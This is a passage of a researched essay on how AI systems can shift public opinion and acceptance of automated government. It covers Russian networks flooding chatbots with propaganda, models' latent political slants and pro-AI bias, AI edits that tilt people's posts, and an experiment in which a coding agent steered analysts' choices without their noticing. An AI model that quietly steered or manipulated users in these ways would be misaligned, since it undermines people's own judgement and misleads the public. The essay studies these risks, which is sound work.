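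The Denver candidate gave voters accurate information that they had lacked, but the same method can also spread propaganda. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg report, describes leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under American, British and EU sanctions. The documents set out plans to influence both people and chatbots through Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks. One plan was to copy Wikipedia for Armenian readers and put Russia-friendly passages into the most popular pages before an election. The documents show what the agency intended, but it depends on government money and so has reason to exaggerate what it can do.

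There is more evidence about the Pravda network. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes it as a group of about 150 websites that repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year, most of which no person has ever read. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, said that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions.

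Other researchers got a much lower figure a month later. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports on 416 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok to 13 questions based on Russian disinformation. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning about the claim. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

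Almost all the citations came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched a Pravda story, such as one about laboratories in Armenia. The researchers concluded that the main problem was data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that the chatbot finds only the propaganda.

But a propagandist can create a data void by inventing a story, since nobody else will have written about it. The think tank Demos seems to have found such cases when it tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian outlet. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning their source. One model confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in mining cryptocurrency at state power stations. The difference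 between 5% and one in six may be due more to the questions than to the chatbots.

A new benefit system is also a data void at first. When the ministry launches it, almost everything on the web about how it works will come from the ministry or the company that built it. An assistant could search carefully, cite its sources and still give the ministry's account, because no claimant has yet had time to write about problems such as a fourteen-month wait for an appeal.

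Controlling the developer probably works better than flooding the web. Centrum.cz reports that Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian. The questions differed from those in the other tests, but the gap is so wide that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

### A slant that nobody asked for

Models also have leanings that no government or campaign requested. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these leanings affect readers. The researchers asked 1,912 Americans to read short accounts of the 1919 Seattle general strike and of the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to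 write as a historian and teacher. The AI summaries were factually accurate.

Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), people who had read the default AI summaries averaged 3.57 and those who had read Wikipedia averaged 3.47, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the AI summary would give the more liberal answers about 54% of the time, assuming answers follow a bell curve.

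GPT-4o's default writing moved readers to the left. When the researchers instructed it to write from a liberal viewpoint, that shift doubled. When they instructed it to write from a conservative viewpoint, readers moved to the right by about as much as the default had moved them to the left.

The default effect is small, and the evidence for it is not very strong. It was no longer clear when the researchers analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Wikipedia has its own slant, so the experiment measured the difference between two sources, not how far either was from neutral. The shift is about four times as large as the one Kalla's covert chatbot produced, but these participants answered immediately after reading, while Kalla measured opinions over eight weeks of ordinary use.

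In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell says the effects "are modest but could compound" if someone often asks chatbots for facts. As with Kalla's result, whether they compound depends on how much of each shift lasts until the next. But people ask factual questions more often than they request political arguments, and they have less reason to be on guard when they read the answers.

### Do models favour AI?

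A leaning towards AI itself would matter more for automated authority than one towards strikes. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus asked 11 models to list five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest or what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about study or start-ups, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments.

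These figures don't show that the models were wrong, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore compared the models' salary estimates with American labour records. In 495 pairs of jobs matched on occupation, state, industry and other details, the AI jobs paid 2.7% more than the non-AI jobs. But when the researchers replaced a job's non-AI title with an AI one and kept the description the same, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10%. The models also overestimated the number of students completing AI degrees and certificates by about 28% more than they did for similar computing courses. In both tests, the difference was in the same direction for all 11 models.

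Overestimating an AI engineer's salary doesn't amount to arguing that AI should govern. The same model could recommend a machine learning degree to a student and tell a benefit claimant that only a person should decide her appeal. Trabelsi and colleagues cite two findings that are closer to the question of AI authority. In one, models expressed more positive attitudes than people did towards artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work). In the other, models sometimes seemed to prefer algorithms to human experts. Both findings still concern AI's abilities and benefits more than its right to decide. A direct test would describe the same benefit office twice, once with caseworkers and once with an AI system, and ask models each time whether claimants ought to accept the office's decisions.

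### When AI edits what people say

People also learn from each other whether a new system is acceptable, and AI increasingly helps write what they say. For more than two years, for example, LinkedIn offered to improve users' posts with AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues told nine models to rewrite people's posts and arguments on 13 disputed topics while preserving the meaning. Separate software then scored how strongly each original and its rewrite supported each side.

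The new versions leaned in consistent directions. Google's Gemma 3, for example, shifted the posts it improved in favour of feminism and against atheism. Models' edits tended to match the opinions they gave when asked directly, but there were exceptions, such as atheism, which they viewed favourably when asked but still edited posts against. An auditor who only asked for a model's opinion of automated benefits could therefore miss how it would rewrite a claimant's complaint about them.

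To estimate how such edits might spread, the researchers used a mathematical model of a social network. Each person repeatedly combines the opinion they started with and the opinions they see in other people's posts, and an AI shifts every post towards a fixed position before others read it. If everyone starts with the same opinion *x*₀ on a scale from 0 to 100, their opinions settle at the value *x* that satisfies

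*x* = λ*x*₀ + (1 − λ)(*mx* + (1 − *m*)ν).

Here λ is the weight people give to their original opinion, ν is the position the AI favours, and *m* is how much of the writer's opinion survives the edit. Suppose everyone starts at 50, the AI favours 100 and *m* is 0.9. The first edit turns a post at 50 into one at 55. People with λ = 0.2 who read such posts move to 54. The AI edits their next posts up to 58.6, and so on. The final result depends heavily on how stubborn people are:

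| Weight on original opinion (λ) | Opinion after it settles |
|---|---|
| 80% | 51 |
| 50% | 55 |
| 20% | 64 |
| 5% | 83 |

When people are flexible, the final shift is much larger than the five points that a single edit added. The shift is smaller when people are stubborn or write some posts themselves. If half the posts in the third row bypassed the AI, opinion would settle at 58 instead of 64.

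Tsirtsis and colleagues observed the slanted edits directly, but they inferred the spread from mathematics and from simulations run partly on data from real social networks. No one has yet observed a population's opinion shift in this way. Opinions on a new benefit system might fall in the lower rows, since most people would have no firm view at first, but claimants whose payments had stopped would be very stubborn.

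### Manufactured agreement

Organisers can use the same technology to make a campaign look like a spontaneous movement. Kunst and colleagues call one method "cyborg propaganda". An organiser sends out an instruction, such as "defend the tax bill", and an AI system writes a different post for each supporter in that person's style. The supporters then publish the posts from their own accounts. Repeated sentences often exposed earlier campaigns, but these posts have little wording in common.

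Kunst and colleagues cite investigative reporting that one such tool, LogiVote, which writes individual comments for users to post, has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a system that profiles political targets and generates content for them, with campaigns aimed at Hong Kong's protest movement and Taiwan's 2024 election. This is evidence that people buy and use the tools, but it doesn't show that the campaigns changed anyone's mind. Kunst and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Schroeder and others on swarms of AI accounts that coordinate with each other and need no human supporters.

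A supporter who posts an AI-written comment may sincerely agree with it, and Kunst and colleagues consider whether these tools could help ordinary people compete with richer interests. But the comments deceive readers if they give the impression that thousands of people reached the same view independently. That impression could keep people quiet even if it persuaded nobody. For example, a claimant who thinks the benefit system is unjust may resign herself to it and give up on an appeal if everyone online seems content.

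### How much would one company control?

Competition makes some of these methods less effective. If one company's assistant started to praise the benefit system, users could compare its answers with a rival's, and journalists could easily report the difference. A secret instruction to an assistant works best when most people use that assistant and seldom check its answers against other sources.

But competing assistants have a lot in common. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from five families had largely similar opinions and slants, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same internet text. A claimant who consulted three assistants might get the ministry's account from all three and mistake their agreement for confirmation. Competition also does little to protect her from a law that binds every company in the country.

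Open models, which anyone can download and modify, make it harder for a government or company to control every assistant. A charity could run one with its own instructions and its own library of appeal decisions, though most people will probably use whatever assistant came with their phone. But openness also helps propagandists, since Waight and colleagues used an open model to show how easily extra training can produce pro-government answers.

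Chatbots are also only one source of information among many. The share of voters who consult them has probably grown since AISI's 2024 survey, but people still watch television and talk to their neighbours. Someone who wanted to control everything the public heard about the benefit system would have to control the other sources too.

It would be easier to control what a claimant learns about her own letter, because no newspaper covers her case, her neighbours may never have had such a letter, and she may consult only one assistant. Critics of the system can also influence the assistant's answer. A welfare charity that published a clear, free page on the fourteen-month wait would give every assistant a source besides the ministry's website, much as the candidate in Denver did for his election.

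## How readily do people accept decisions by machines?

The claimant probably already has a view on whether a computer should decide her benefit, whatever her assistant says about the letter. Surveys of such views seem to contradict each other, in large part because pollsters asked different questions. In some, most people appear to prefer AI to politicians, while in others hardly anyone wants AI to replace politicians.

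### Better than a politician

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs global surveys about AI, questioned more than 6,000 people in 70 countries for its 2025 index. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

The 58% is a comparison, and it seems to measure a belief about whether AI or government representatives would make better decisions. It is separate from the share of people who trust chatbots, which was 55%. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, an earlier summary, suggests this reading. In three rounds between March and August 2025, with about 1,000 people in each, participants tended to agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. CIP presents this as evidence that people trust chatbots more than representatives.

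Someone could agree with that statement and still have a low opinion of AI. A voter who rates chatbots four out of ten and her parliament two out of ten would be among the 58%, so contempt for politicians can raise the figure, as can admiration for AI. The sample also averages fewer than 100 people per country across all rounds, and respondents answered through an AI-enabled interface, which may have put off people who dislike AI.

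CIP also found that 55% of people trust AI chatbots, but only about 34% trust the companies that make them. This result may matter more for persuasion, because it is some evidence that people would believe claims from a chatbot that they would doubt from its maker.

The highest support for actual rule by AI comes from an American poll of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, conducted in autumn 2025 and reported in Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*. In the poll, 41% supported a proposal to take power away from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions, while 49% opposed it and 10% were unsure. Opponents felt more strongly, with 35% of all respondents strongly against the proposal and 21% strongly in favour.

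The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll and presented the results as a warning, and a high figure makes that warning more dramatic. At least one question also gave people a reason to say yes. It proposed that AI should control the world's largest militaries in order to reduce deaths in war, and 35% agreed. If the policy question included a similar promise, the 41% is probably too high.

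Donald Kendal of the institute thinks many respondents consider existing institutions so broken that AI could hardly do worse. This seems plausible, and if he is right, the answer is partly a protest. Respondents can protest this way without consequences because nobody is about to replace Congress with a computer.

People may also give a pollster the same answer while imagining quite different systems. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies AI agents that predict how an individual citizen would judge policy proposals, so that citizens could take part in more decisions than they have time to study. A voter who has this in mind wants more say over policy, while another may picture a single unelected system in Washington.

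### Helping officials and replacing them

Surveys that ask about particular uses of AI in government find much less enthusiasm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six good outcomes. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) gives these averages across member countries:

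| Outcome | Share of people who are confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

The largest group, 35% of people, were confident of none of the six outcomes. The OECD calls this group "very skeptical", which may be too strong. Only a score of six or more out of ten counted as confident, so the group would seem to include anyone who chose five every time. For each outcome, up to a quarter of respondents were neutral or didn't know.

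More people expect AI to improve services than expect it to treat them fairly. This resembles Abiri's distinction between performing well and having the right to decide, and it suggests that the benefit ministry could more easily convince people that its system is cheap than that it is fair. An earlier OECD survey asked about a similar case, AI that helps to process and approve applications for social programmes. 40% of people thought it would be good for users, 25% thought it wouldn't, and 30% were uncertain. A campaign for or against such a system could sway many of those who were uncertain.

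Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, asked separately about AI that helps politicians and AI that takes their place. In November 2024 they surveyed people in Britain and Japan, who rated their support from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"):

| Proposed use of AI | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
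| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest possible rating to AI that takes decisions for politicians, and almost half did the same for AI that only helps them. The word "robots" may have lowered support for the second proposal by bringing films to mind. The analysis left out people who answered "don't know" or skipped a relevant question, about a quarter of the British sample.

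Young people were more favourable in both countries, but not by enough to match the American poll. In Britain, support for AI that takes decisions was roughly 0.3 points higher among people 30 years younger, which would still leave the average 20-year-old below 2. Either young Americans differ a great deal from young Britons, or the way the pollsters asked accounts for much of the gap.

In a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich, participants also accepted AI that assisted political decision-makers but not AI that decided alone. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and concluded that people tend to support AI where it seems to add to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis. They are more sceptical where it seems to replace human judgement or threaten their rights.

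### Trusting a tool

Someone can believe that AI would make better decisions than her member of parliament and still not want it in parliament. Similarly, a driver may trust her satnav more than her own sense of direction, but she can ignore it without penalty if she prefers the coast road. Her trust doesn't give the satnav the right to close that road, or to direct a neighbour who never bought a satnav.

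Someone who trusts a tool mostly expects it to serve her own purposes, whereas accepting an authority means accepting that it may bind her when she disagrees and may bind people who never trusted it. Agreeing in a survey that AI would make better decisions is therefore not the same as agreeing to obey it.

Pickering and colleagues' results fit this distinction. In Japan, each extra point of agreement that AI has many beneficial applications, on a seven-point scale, went with 0.18 points more support for AI that assists politicians, but only 0.07 points more for AI that makes decisions in their place. In Britain, the figures were 0.23 and 0.08. People who see AI as a useful technology seem only slightly more willing than others to let it govern.

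However, Japanese respondents who felt they knew how AI could help them were more supportive of both uses, by about the same amount. Perhaps people who get used to relying on AI become more willing to be governed by it. Or people who like new technology may both learn to use it and welcome it everywhere. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations.

### Calling the chatbot "Master"

Poll answers about an imaginary parliament may have little connection to how people treat an AI system they already use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic.

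The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions they would not otherwise have chosen. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test, over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of "moderate" would count as agreement when the human had chosen "severe".

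The researchers also rated what they call authority projection, which means treating the AI as an authority with superior or definitive guidance. Anthropic published the approximate frequencies of the severe cases:

| Pattern | What counted as severe | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
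| Potential to distort actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | The user openly submits to the AI as a sovereign or divine authority | 1 in 3,900 |

In severe cases of authority projection, people called Claude "Master", "daddy" or "guru", asked its permission for everyday decisions and wrote things like "I submit". Mild cases occurred in about 1 in 175 conversations, and in these people might only tell Claude that it was the expert on some subject.

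Moderate cases, at about 1 in 8,500, were rarer than severe ones. If people moved gradually from respect to submission, we would expect more moderate cases. Some of the severe cases may be role play, with the user playing a submissive character from the start, as titles like "Master" suggest. But users also deferred to Claude on money and physical safety, so probably not all of it was role play.

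Even a rare pattern can occur often when a chatbot is widely used. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, of which about 26,000 would involve severe authority projection. The number of people would be smaller, because a user who has several of these conversations is counted each time.

These figures can't show how many people were harmed, because the researchers mainly measured the potential for harm. They could seldom tell from a transcript what someone valued beforehand or did next. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, signs that a user had acted against their own values. They consider these lower bounds, since people who regret following advice may never go back and tell the chatbot. They also don't treat deference as harmful in itself, because deferring to a doctor,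 for example, is often sensible.

The study provides even less evidence about automated government. A woman who asks Claude's permission to go out has submitted to it voluntarily and can close the chat. Her conversation doesn't show whether she thinks an AI system should be allowed to cut her neighbour's benefit. About 3% of conversations about law and government had moderate or severe potential for distortion, a higher share than for most subjects, compared with almost none in software development. But a person in one of these conversations might only have asked how to word a complaint to the council and accepted whatever Claude wrote.

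Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Approval fell below average where users appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a relative a message that Claude had written. It stayed high among people who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. High satisfaction with an automated adviser is therefore poor evidence that it serves people well, and a developer who trains an assistant on such ratings could be rewarding it for replacing users' own judgement.

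Among the rated conversations, those with potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't say why, though the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed.

Stanford researchers studied how people work with Claude and found that users generally did not simply hand tasks over to it, according to Webull. But users were especially likely to bring it consequential work when they wanted professional guidance on legal and financial questions. A claimant who has a letter she doesn't understand is in a similar position.

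### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin on whether professionals keep to their own judgement when they work with an AI agent. The researchers gave 50 professional analysts data from a fictional farming cooperative and asked whether the cooperative should extend an advisory service to all its farms or end the service. The analysts worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs.

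Each analyst had to make four choices about method, each with two reasonable options. For example, they could measure productivity as crop per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and estimate the effect on all the cooperative's farms or only on those that had enrolled. For each choice, the researchers tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favour, and didn't tell the analyst. The agent argued for that option but was not allowed to misrepresent the data and had to give way if the evidence went against it.

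The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Agreement ranged from 81% on which farms to include to 92% on how to measure productivity. If the agent had had no influence, they would have matched the coin about half the time. Suppose that the agent settled a share *f* of the choices and the analysts made the rest independently, matching the coin in half of them. Then

*f* + (1 − *f*)/2 = 0.86,

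which gives *f* = 0.72. On this simple reading, the coin toss decided about seven choices in ten.

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had stated a preference before the agent gave its view switched in 60% of cases when it argued for the other option, but in only 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used at least one of the agent's arguments to explain their choices, sometimes in nearly the same words, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. About half of those who answered a final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

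IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither experience, education nor distrust of AI reliably protected experts from being led astray by it. But the study had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between veterans and beginners.

The analysts may have deferred to the agent, or it may simply have convinced them. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that following a persuasive and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's intellectual independence. That is true of each analyst taken alone. An analyst who chose yield per hectare could give good reasons for it, but if the coin had landed the other way, she would probably have given equally good reasons for yield per unit of cost. She had judged the argument in front of her without giving the other side the same attention.

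The experiment had no group with a human adviser, who might have been just as persuasive, so it can't show that people defer to AI more than to each other. The researchers had also deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to measure their influence. An ordinary assistant might only mention both options, which would influence people less.

The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of the analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. The evidence for this effect is also weaker, because in the main analysis chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about 7% of the time. By then the analysts had a result, and the cooperative's board had said that the service should raise productivity by about 3% to 4%. A clear rule seems to leave less room for influence, although the agent had already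 influenced the choices that produced the result.

This suggests that an AI adviser would have most influence over officials where the rules leave them discretion. Whether a claimant earned more than the limit last month has a definite answer, but two caseworkers could reasonably disagree about whether her illness "substantially" restricts her work. An adviser that always leaned the same way on such questions could decide a great many cases.

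Following the agent may still have been wise. Three of the 50 analysts who worked with it made serious errors, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without one. As Mediafax notes, the second group had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain the whole difference. But an analyst who expects to make fewer mistakes with an agent's help has a good reason to use it, and may adopt its preferences while relying on it for programming.

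### Deference without belief

The analysts were in charge throughout, and many thought the conclusions were their own. None of them had to believe that Claude had a right to decide anything. An AI system could gain great influence over public decisions in the same way, while everyone involved still said that people should decide.

Acceptance can start when a ready answer makes people less likely to notice that they don't know. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues, in which 3,132 people faced difficult questions and could always answer "I don't know". Far fewer people chose that answer when they saw deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

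Expertise may help less than one would hope. An article in The Transmitter cites a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the aid. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but the result is a reason not to assume that the best experts will catch the machine's mistakes.

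Checking also takes time. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything her AI agents produced. If the agents are reliable, most of that reading will seem wasted. A professor of information systems at Drexel University describes how an employee may learn over months of working with a reliable system that her checks rarely change the result, but still be expected to step in when it fails.

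Suppose a caseworker in the benefit ministry signs decisions drafted by an AI system, and one draft in 50 is wrong. A careful check takes her 20 minutes, so she checks 24 files in an eight-hour day and finds a mistake about once every two days. A colleague who skims gets through three times as many. The mistakes he misses come to light only if a claimant appeals, and an appeal takes fourteen months. Before long, managers expect everyone to work at his speed. Caseworkers still have the legal authority to decide, and they would say that they do, but the system now determines nearly every outcome.

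The public may accept this arrangement more easily than an openly automated one. People in Britain, Japan and Germany all preferred AI that assists to AI that decides, and the ministry could truthfully say that its system only assists. But the analysts' agent also only assisted, so the distinction that matters most to survey respondents may describe an AI's official role better than it describes who determines the result.

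The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* quotes the researchers' warning that arbitrary AI preferences could influence important policy decisions if experts defer to agents without noticing. According to IT之家, the researchers also worry that teams using the same model could reach a false consensus.

None of this would show up in a survey as perceived legitimacy, at least at first. A caseworker who signs whatever the system drafts may think that machines have no business deciding who gets benefits. Over time, though, the habit could make a formal transfer of power look like a small step. The ministry might propose removing the caseworkers on the grounds that they had agreed with the system in 98% of cases. That rate wouldn't show that the system was accurate, since the analysts agreed with a coin toss in 86% of their cases. To find out how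 often the system was right, the ministry would need some caseworkers to decide before they saw its drafts.

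## Can messages change how people see automated authority?

If the ministry wanted to remove its caseworkers, it would have to persuade a public that mostly prefers AI to assist officials, not replace them. Chatbots can change people's opinions on housing or taxes, but views about who should make decisions might be harder to change. Several experiments have tested whether these views can change by giving people a short message, or just a pair of questions, and then asking them about AI in public life.

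### An algorithm for a boss

Some technology experts expect people to accept automated decisions once they get used to them. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv compared the effects of experience and information in an experiment that followed more than 1,500 American workers on Amazon's online market for small paid jobs. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarises the experiment.

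In February 2023, a survey asked the workers whether they would support using an algorithm instead of a person for public decisions such as where to send police patrols, who should get parole and how to allocate food stamps. It then offered them more work, either rating comments for $3 or cataloguing texts for $1. Three days later, the workers who came back were told which task they had got, and that either an algorithm or a member of staff had chosen it. In fact, the researchers had assigned both the task and the supposed decision-maker at random, and the two tasks involved the same work.

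The message was part of a work task in which each worker read eight expert comments and rated their tone. Some workers read comments about AI, with seven on one side and one on the other, while the rest read about fashion. Four to seven days later, what looked like an unrelated employer asked them again about algorithms in government.

Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the job. One complained that "an algorithm doesn't know me personally". But their views on AI in government hardly changed, even when the algorithm had given them the worse-paid task. The estimated effect of having an algorithmic boss on the researchers' index of support was between 0.001 and 0.010, which could easily be due to chance.

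Comments in favour of AI raised the index by about 0.044 compared with comments about fashion. For one decision, where to step up enforcement against illegal building, the favourable comments raised support for using AI by 12 percentage points and the unfavourable ones lowered it by 8. A general change of mood can't explain the results, because cheerful comments about fashion had no such effect and comments about AI didn't change views on unrelated policies such as background checks for gun buyers.

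The comments also changed views on using AI in decisions about food stamps and homeless shelters, but had little effect on views about parole or restraining orders, where support for AI had been lowest from the start. A campaign for automated benefits might therefore succeed in a country where one for automated sentencing would fail.

The researchers also asked which comment was most convincing. Of the workers who read favourable comments, 26% chose one about AI's accuracy and 21% one about safety at work. Only 7% chose the comment that human judges get tired or emotional. Those who read unfavourable comments most often mentioned racial discrimination (about 26%) and the use of data about groups to judge individuals (23%).

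Favourable comments persuaded both sceptics and people who already liked the idea. Unfavourable comments made supporters less keen but had little effect on sceptics. Perhaps the sceptics had already heard those objections and were sceptical because of them.

Many of the comments were predictions or opinions, although King's College London describes them as factual and objective information. The workers who read about AI also got a very lopsided selection, closer to the tax office's leaflet than to the auditors' report. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a one-sided selection of expert opinion can change views on automated government, and that some of the change lasts at least several days. Margalit and Raviv point out that the shifts were limited, and conclude that people's views are not easily manipulated. That seems fair for eight comments read once, but a ministry could repeat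 its message for years.

The result on experience also has limits, because the algorithm made only one decision and at most $2 depended on it. A claimant who can't pay her rent after an automated decision might well change her mind about AI in government. Margalit and Raviv suggest studying people after an AI system has approved or refused their application for a visa, permit or benefit.

### Appeals to an emergency

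Instead of praising AI, a government could say that a problem is too urgent for ordinary procedures. Political scientists call this securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat serious enough to justify extraordinary measures. People in an emergency might care more about speed and less about having a say. Or they might want to know exactly who is responsible, which would count against AI.

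*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) tested this on 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Participants read a text of about 250 words on how a region chose sites for wind turbines. In one version, an AI system proposed the sites using technical data, geographical data and data on local acceptance, and in the other, a citizens' council proposed them. Regional officials made the final decision in both. Half of the participants also read a quotation from the economics minister, Robert Habeck, who called energy a weapon and said that Germany needed more renewable energy to be secure.

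Participants then judged the process on scales from 1 to 5:

| Judgement | AI proposes, no security message | AI proposes, security message | Council proposes, no security message | Council proposes, security message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens could influence the process | 2.76 | 2.79 | 2.98 | 3.04 |
| The process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate | 3.09 | 3.16 | 3.08 | 3.20 |
| The process would achieve its goals | 3.42 | 3.50 | 3.40 | 3.51 |
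| The decision was acceptable | 3.30 | 3.34 | 3.33 | 3.42 |

The security message raised ratings of the AI version by less than 0.1 points, and ratings of the citizens' council version by at least as much. All of these changes could be due to chance. The only clear difference was that people thought citizens had more influence when a council proposed the sites, which is unsurprising because the council consisted of citizens. We can learn little about AI itself from this result.

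The study can rule out a large effect but not a modest one. On the question about citizens' influence, for example, the message might have narrowed the gap between the council and the AI by up to 0.2 points, or widened it by up to 0.25. Germans in 2022 also already tended to see energy as a security matter, even without reading the minister's quotation. People who hadn't read it rated the part a national security threat played in the decision at almost 2.8 out of 5 on average, compared with about 3.4 for those who had.

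A simpler explanation is that Habeck was arguing for wind power, not for AI. Someone could agree with everything he said and still have no reason to prefer an AI system to a council. Similarly, if the benefit ministry declared its backlog of claims a national emergency, it would also have to convince people that AI was the remedy.

### Messages about the humans

A message might increase support for AI without mentioning it, by making people think less of the officials it would replace. *Ad Machina* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) tested this with the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which sets the country's base interest rate. Donald Trump, a Republican, first appointed Jerome Powell, its chair at the time, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, later reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully connect him with either party.

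In the summer of 2024, researchers asked about 2,500 Americans whether they would support letting AI set the interest rate. People who had read that a president from the opposing party appointed Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell were more supportive than those who had read that a president from their own party did. The researchers estimate that coming to see Powell as aligned with the opposing party increased support for AI by over 45%.

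That estimate applies only to people whose view of Powell the message changed. Many of the others probably already knew who appointed him, or didn't take in what they read. If the message changed the views of one person in five, for example, the average effect across the whole sample would be about a fifth as large.

DiGiuseppe and colleagues predicted this result because they thought people might see AI as less partisan than a politician's appointee. If they are right, some of this support is likely to be temporary. A Democrat who prefers an algorithm to a Republican's appointee has less reason to prefer it once a Democrat makes the appointment. If a government wanted to hand decisions to AI, its own supporters would see little need for the change, and its opponents might not trust it to build the system.

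Even the order of two questions can make AI look better. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey of more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents rated how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job, once if AI made the decision and once if human recruiters did. The researchers randomly varied which question came first.

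*Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, from the University of Exeter, reports that people were less worried about AI if they were first asked about human recruiters, and more worried about human recruiters if they were first asked about AI. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, concludes that public concerns about AI bias are not fixed.

A survey this large can detect very small shifts, so the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its importance. Participants also answered both questions in the same survey, and fear of discrimination is only one reason to reject an authority. But the finding suggests that the benefit ministry could easily produce a favourable poll without making any argument. It could ask people whether an official had ever treated them unfairly, then ask what they thought of its AI system, and publish the answers to the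 second question.

This seems to conflict with Margalit and Raviv's finding that few workers were convinced by the comment about human tiredness and emotion. Perhaps people don't notice how much a comparison affects them, or remembering a rude official may change their views more than reading an expert's general remark about human weakness.

### Warnings that the AI takes sides

If AI benefits from seeming neutral, it should lose support when people think it is partisan. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk each person out of one such belief over three exchanges.

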